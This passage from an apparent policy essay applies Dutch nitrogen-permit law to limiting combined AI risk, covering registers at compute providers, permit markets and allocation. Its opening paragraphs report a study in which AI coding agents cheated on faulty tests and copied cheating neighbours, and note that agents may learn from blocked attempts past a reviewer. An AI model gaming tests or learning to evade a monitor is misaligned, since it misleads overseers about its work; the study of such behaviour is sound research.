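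Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

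That last result suggests that the spread depends heavily on the task. The comparison between neighbours is also weaker evidence than the smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80 percent of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the study does not show how often cheating starts or spreads among agents doing real work. Still, it shows that a low failure rate when a model is tested alone can be a very poor guide to how that model behaves in a group.

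Agents also cheated when the record contained no example to copy. In another experiment, Vaid told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A company that put such an ordinary sentence in the standard instructions for all its customers' agents would give them all the same flaw.

Such influence changes the earlier calculation. Suppose the 50 systems are independent except that, when one fails, each of the other 49 has a 10 percent chance of copying the failure. One failure then leads to almost five more on average. The chance of at least one incident stays at 9.5 percent, but the average number of incidents rises from 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 a year, even if the copied failures cause no others. No developer could discover this by testing only its own system. An authority following Article 6(3) would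 have to look for it, because it must assess each project in combination with other plans and projects.

### The four rules at a compute provider

Suppose all 50 systems run at one compute provider (a company that rents out computers in its data centres) and a law limits the combined risk of attacks on hospital networks. The rules for programmes of small contributions, which follow from the Dutch nitrogen rulings, would then apply as follows.

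Counting every contribution requires knowing what is running. The provider knows how much compute each customer uses but often not what for, and each developer knows its own model but not the other systems on the same compute. Both earn money when a system is admitted, so a public authority should make the final finding instead, as under Article 6(3). It would work from a register in which the provider enters each customer and its compute use, and the developer enters the underlying model, the tools the system can operate, and whether it shares records with other agents.

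The register would also have to cover other providers, because the same model may run in five companies' data centres and an attack launched from any of them can reach the same hospital. In the nitrogen cases, a barn counts if its emissions reach the heath. Likewise, an AI system would count if it could affect the hospital networks, whichever provider runs it. Providers would only be a convenient place to collect information.

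Only benefits that are certain would count towards the limit. The authority would ignore a provider's promise of a better filter next year. If the filter was already running and had stopped 450 of 500 realistic attacks in an independent test, the provider could claim credit for about 87 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, rather than 90. Even that would be too generous if other agents learned from blocked attempts what to try. Vaid's reviewer caught more than 99 percent of cheats, but that figure leaves out the agents that copied the cheats it had caught. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might solve the problem, but Vaid leaves this for future research, so the authority couldn't count it yet.

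Under the additionality rule, the provider cannot make room for new systems with risk reductions it already had to make. Suppose the authority has found that the hospitals can tolerate an average of 0.08 incidents a year. The 50 systems cause 0.1, so the provider must retire ten of them, which makes no room for new ones. If it retires two more to make room, it may admit two new systems with the same risk. Repairing a security hole that the provider was already obliged to repair would not make room either. Retiring an image generator also would not make room for an agent that can break into networks.

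Once the limit is reached, the authority refuses the next applicant, however small its own contribution. That is harsh if the applicant's system is safer than those already running. The authority could make this less harsh because providers can reduce their customers' use within hours. If the hospitals turned out to be more vulnerable than expected, the authority could order every provider to cut high-risk use by 10 percent, while the Dutch government has to buy out farms or withdraw permits one at a time. Where the risk comes from a shared flaw, the authority should refuse systems that are too similar to those already running. It might approve an applicant with a different model but refuse one that relied on the same model as 30 others.

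### Why compute is a poor measure of harm

Nitrogen damages a heath when it lands there, regardless of who emitted it or why, whereas compute causes comparable harm only through how it is used. A thousand chips forecasting the weather for a year may endanger nobody, while a few chips running a stolen model for an afternoon could help an attacker break into a hospital's computer systems. Under a limit on total compute, the weather forecasting would count as much the greater danger.

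Some uses of compute also reduce risk. Suppose the provider uses 5 percent more compute to run a system that monitors the other 50 for signs of attack. Under a limit on compute, this would count as additional pollution, and the easiest way to comply might be to switch the monitor off.

Dutch officials face a milder version of the same problem, because they have to estimate harm from inputs. In the Middenmeer decision, the province assumed that 8.5 percent of the nitrogen in manure escapes as ammonia, compared with 3.9 percent for artificial fertiliser. AERIUS then estimates where the ammonia lands, and ecologists judge its effects there. An AI regulator could in principle use similar factors to convert an hour of compute into risk, depending on the model, its safeguards and its users. But the Dutch factors are based on years of farm measurements. No comparable measurements exist for AI, and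 the factors would change with every new model and every trick that users discover.

### Tradable permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Christoph proposed building such factors into a market. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would need permits for their compute, and could buy these at auction and trade them. Independent evaluators would set a multiplier for each developer, so that a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than compliance.

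Suppose the cap is 10 units, each worth 10²⁶ operations, and a typical run uses one unit of compute. With a multiplier of 2, each run would count as two units, so developers could make five runs. With a multiplier of 0.5, they could make twenty. This gives every developer a financial reason to improve its safeguards. A flat cap doesn't provide that reason, and neither does a yes-or-no test once a developer has passed it.

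Christoph argues for using compute because it is easy to count, since providers already meter and bill it, while judgements about what a model can do are subjective. But setting the multiplier requires those same judgements. If evaluators give a dangerous model a multiplier of 0.5 when it should be 2, its developer needs only a quarter of the permits it should have. The scheme also assumes that risk grows in proportion to compute, but a run ten times as large may produce a model that can do something no smaller model could. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and wants permits to supplement evaluations and other rules. Christoph also expects developers to split up their runs to stay below any threshold.

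The choice of carbon as a model also matters because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. A factory in Spain can therefore sell permits to one in Poland without making the damage worse. Nitrogen harms the place where it lands, so a reduction at one heath cannot make up for an increase at another. AI risk has features of both, since instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous wherever the model was trained, while a system that controls one city's water endangers that city.

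Trading permits could also make linked failures more likely. If the most profitable developer buys most of the permits, more customers will depend on one company's models even if the market stays within its cap. A cap on training also does little to limit the risk from the 50 systems in the example, because they are already trained and their risk depends on how many people use them and for what.

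A permit market also differs in principle from the no-adverse-effect test, because a company with enough money can pay for a dangerous run even if a high multiplier makes it expensive. Under Article 6(3), no payment can replace the finding that a project will do no harm. The two could work together if a model first had to pass the test and only then needed permits for its share of the remaining risk. Mistakes in the multiplier would then do less harm.

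### What a total limit could rest on

The critical load for nitrogen is based on observed effects on plants. Limits on the physical burden of data centres can have an equally firm basis, such as the capacity of a power line or the amount of water that can be taken from a river. But there is no known amount of compute at which hospitals become unsafe. The EU and the FRONTIER Act use thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively, to decide which models need attention. This is reasonable, but neither threshold is based on measured damage.

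For independent incidents, the authority could base the limit on the condition of the protected barrier, measured by how many hospital networks testers can break into each year. If testers broke into more networks than in the baseline year, the authority would tighten the limit on new systems, without needing to know how much each existing system had contributed to the increase.

For linked failures, it is better to base limits on how much society can lose at once. Suppose a region has 20 hospitals and can take in the patients of four if their computer systems fail. The authority could then rule that no more than four may rely on the same model unless the others have a tested way to work without it. It could check the figure of four in a drill and raise it by paying for spare beds. This rule doesn't require estimating the probability of a flaw, which nobody can do well. But the authority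 must know which hospitals share a model, a filter or a provider, which can be hard to trace when a hospital buys software from a firm that rents its model from another.

Compute would still have a role. Large amounts of it are hard to hide, so the authority can use meter readings to decide where to look. Providers can also enforce a decision by cutting off a customer. Neither use depends on harm being proportional to compute.

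### Who gets the remaining room

Suppose the limit leaves room for five more systems and 20 developers apply, all of whom have passed their own tests. The easiest method is to admit them in order of application. This is cheap to administer and hard to manipulate, and people who invested because they had a permit can rely on it.

But going by order of arrival favours whoever is already there. In April 2026, for example, a Dutch court ruling kept a planned Goodman Group data centre off the congested high-voltage grid (W.Media, *Goodman reviews Dutch court decision blocking grid connection*, 2026). In AI, order of arrival would also reward speed. Developers would apply for models they had not finished, and established companies would keep old systems running just to hold their places. Licences that expire, and lapse early if unused, would reduce both problems.

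An auction gives the room to the developers who will pay most. It raises money for the public, some of which Christoph would spend on auditors and testing in poorer countries. Newcomers can compete if they have backers. However, bids reflect expected profit. If an advertising company offers 10 million euros for a place and a group of public hospitals can afford only 1 million, the advertiser wins even if the hospitals' system would save lives. The largest developers could also bid for places mainly to keep rivals out.

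A reserve sets aside some of the room for particular uses. Şimşek examines reserving capacity on accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, for applications that an independent body has certified as serving the public interest. The aim is mainly to justify AI's environmental impact, but the same method could divide up a limited amount of risk. The certificate is the weak point because, as with a presumed public interest, it would have to cover a specific use, and the certifier would have to check that the compute went to that use. Companies would also lobby over what counts as the public interest, as they do over which projects count as strategic under EU law.

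A combination of allocation methods is probably best. With five places, the authority might reserve one for a certified public use, auction three for two years each and hold back the last in case it has overestimated the total. Carbon regulators learned this caution after they issued too many permits and the price collapsed. The authority should also cap how many places one developer or one underlying model can hold, since otherwise the highest bidders could fill every place with systems that share the same flaw.
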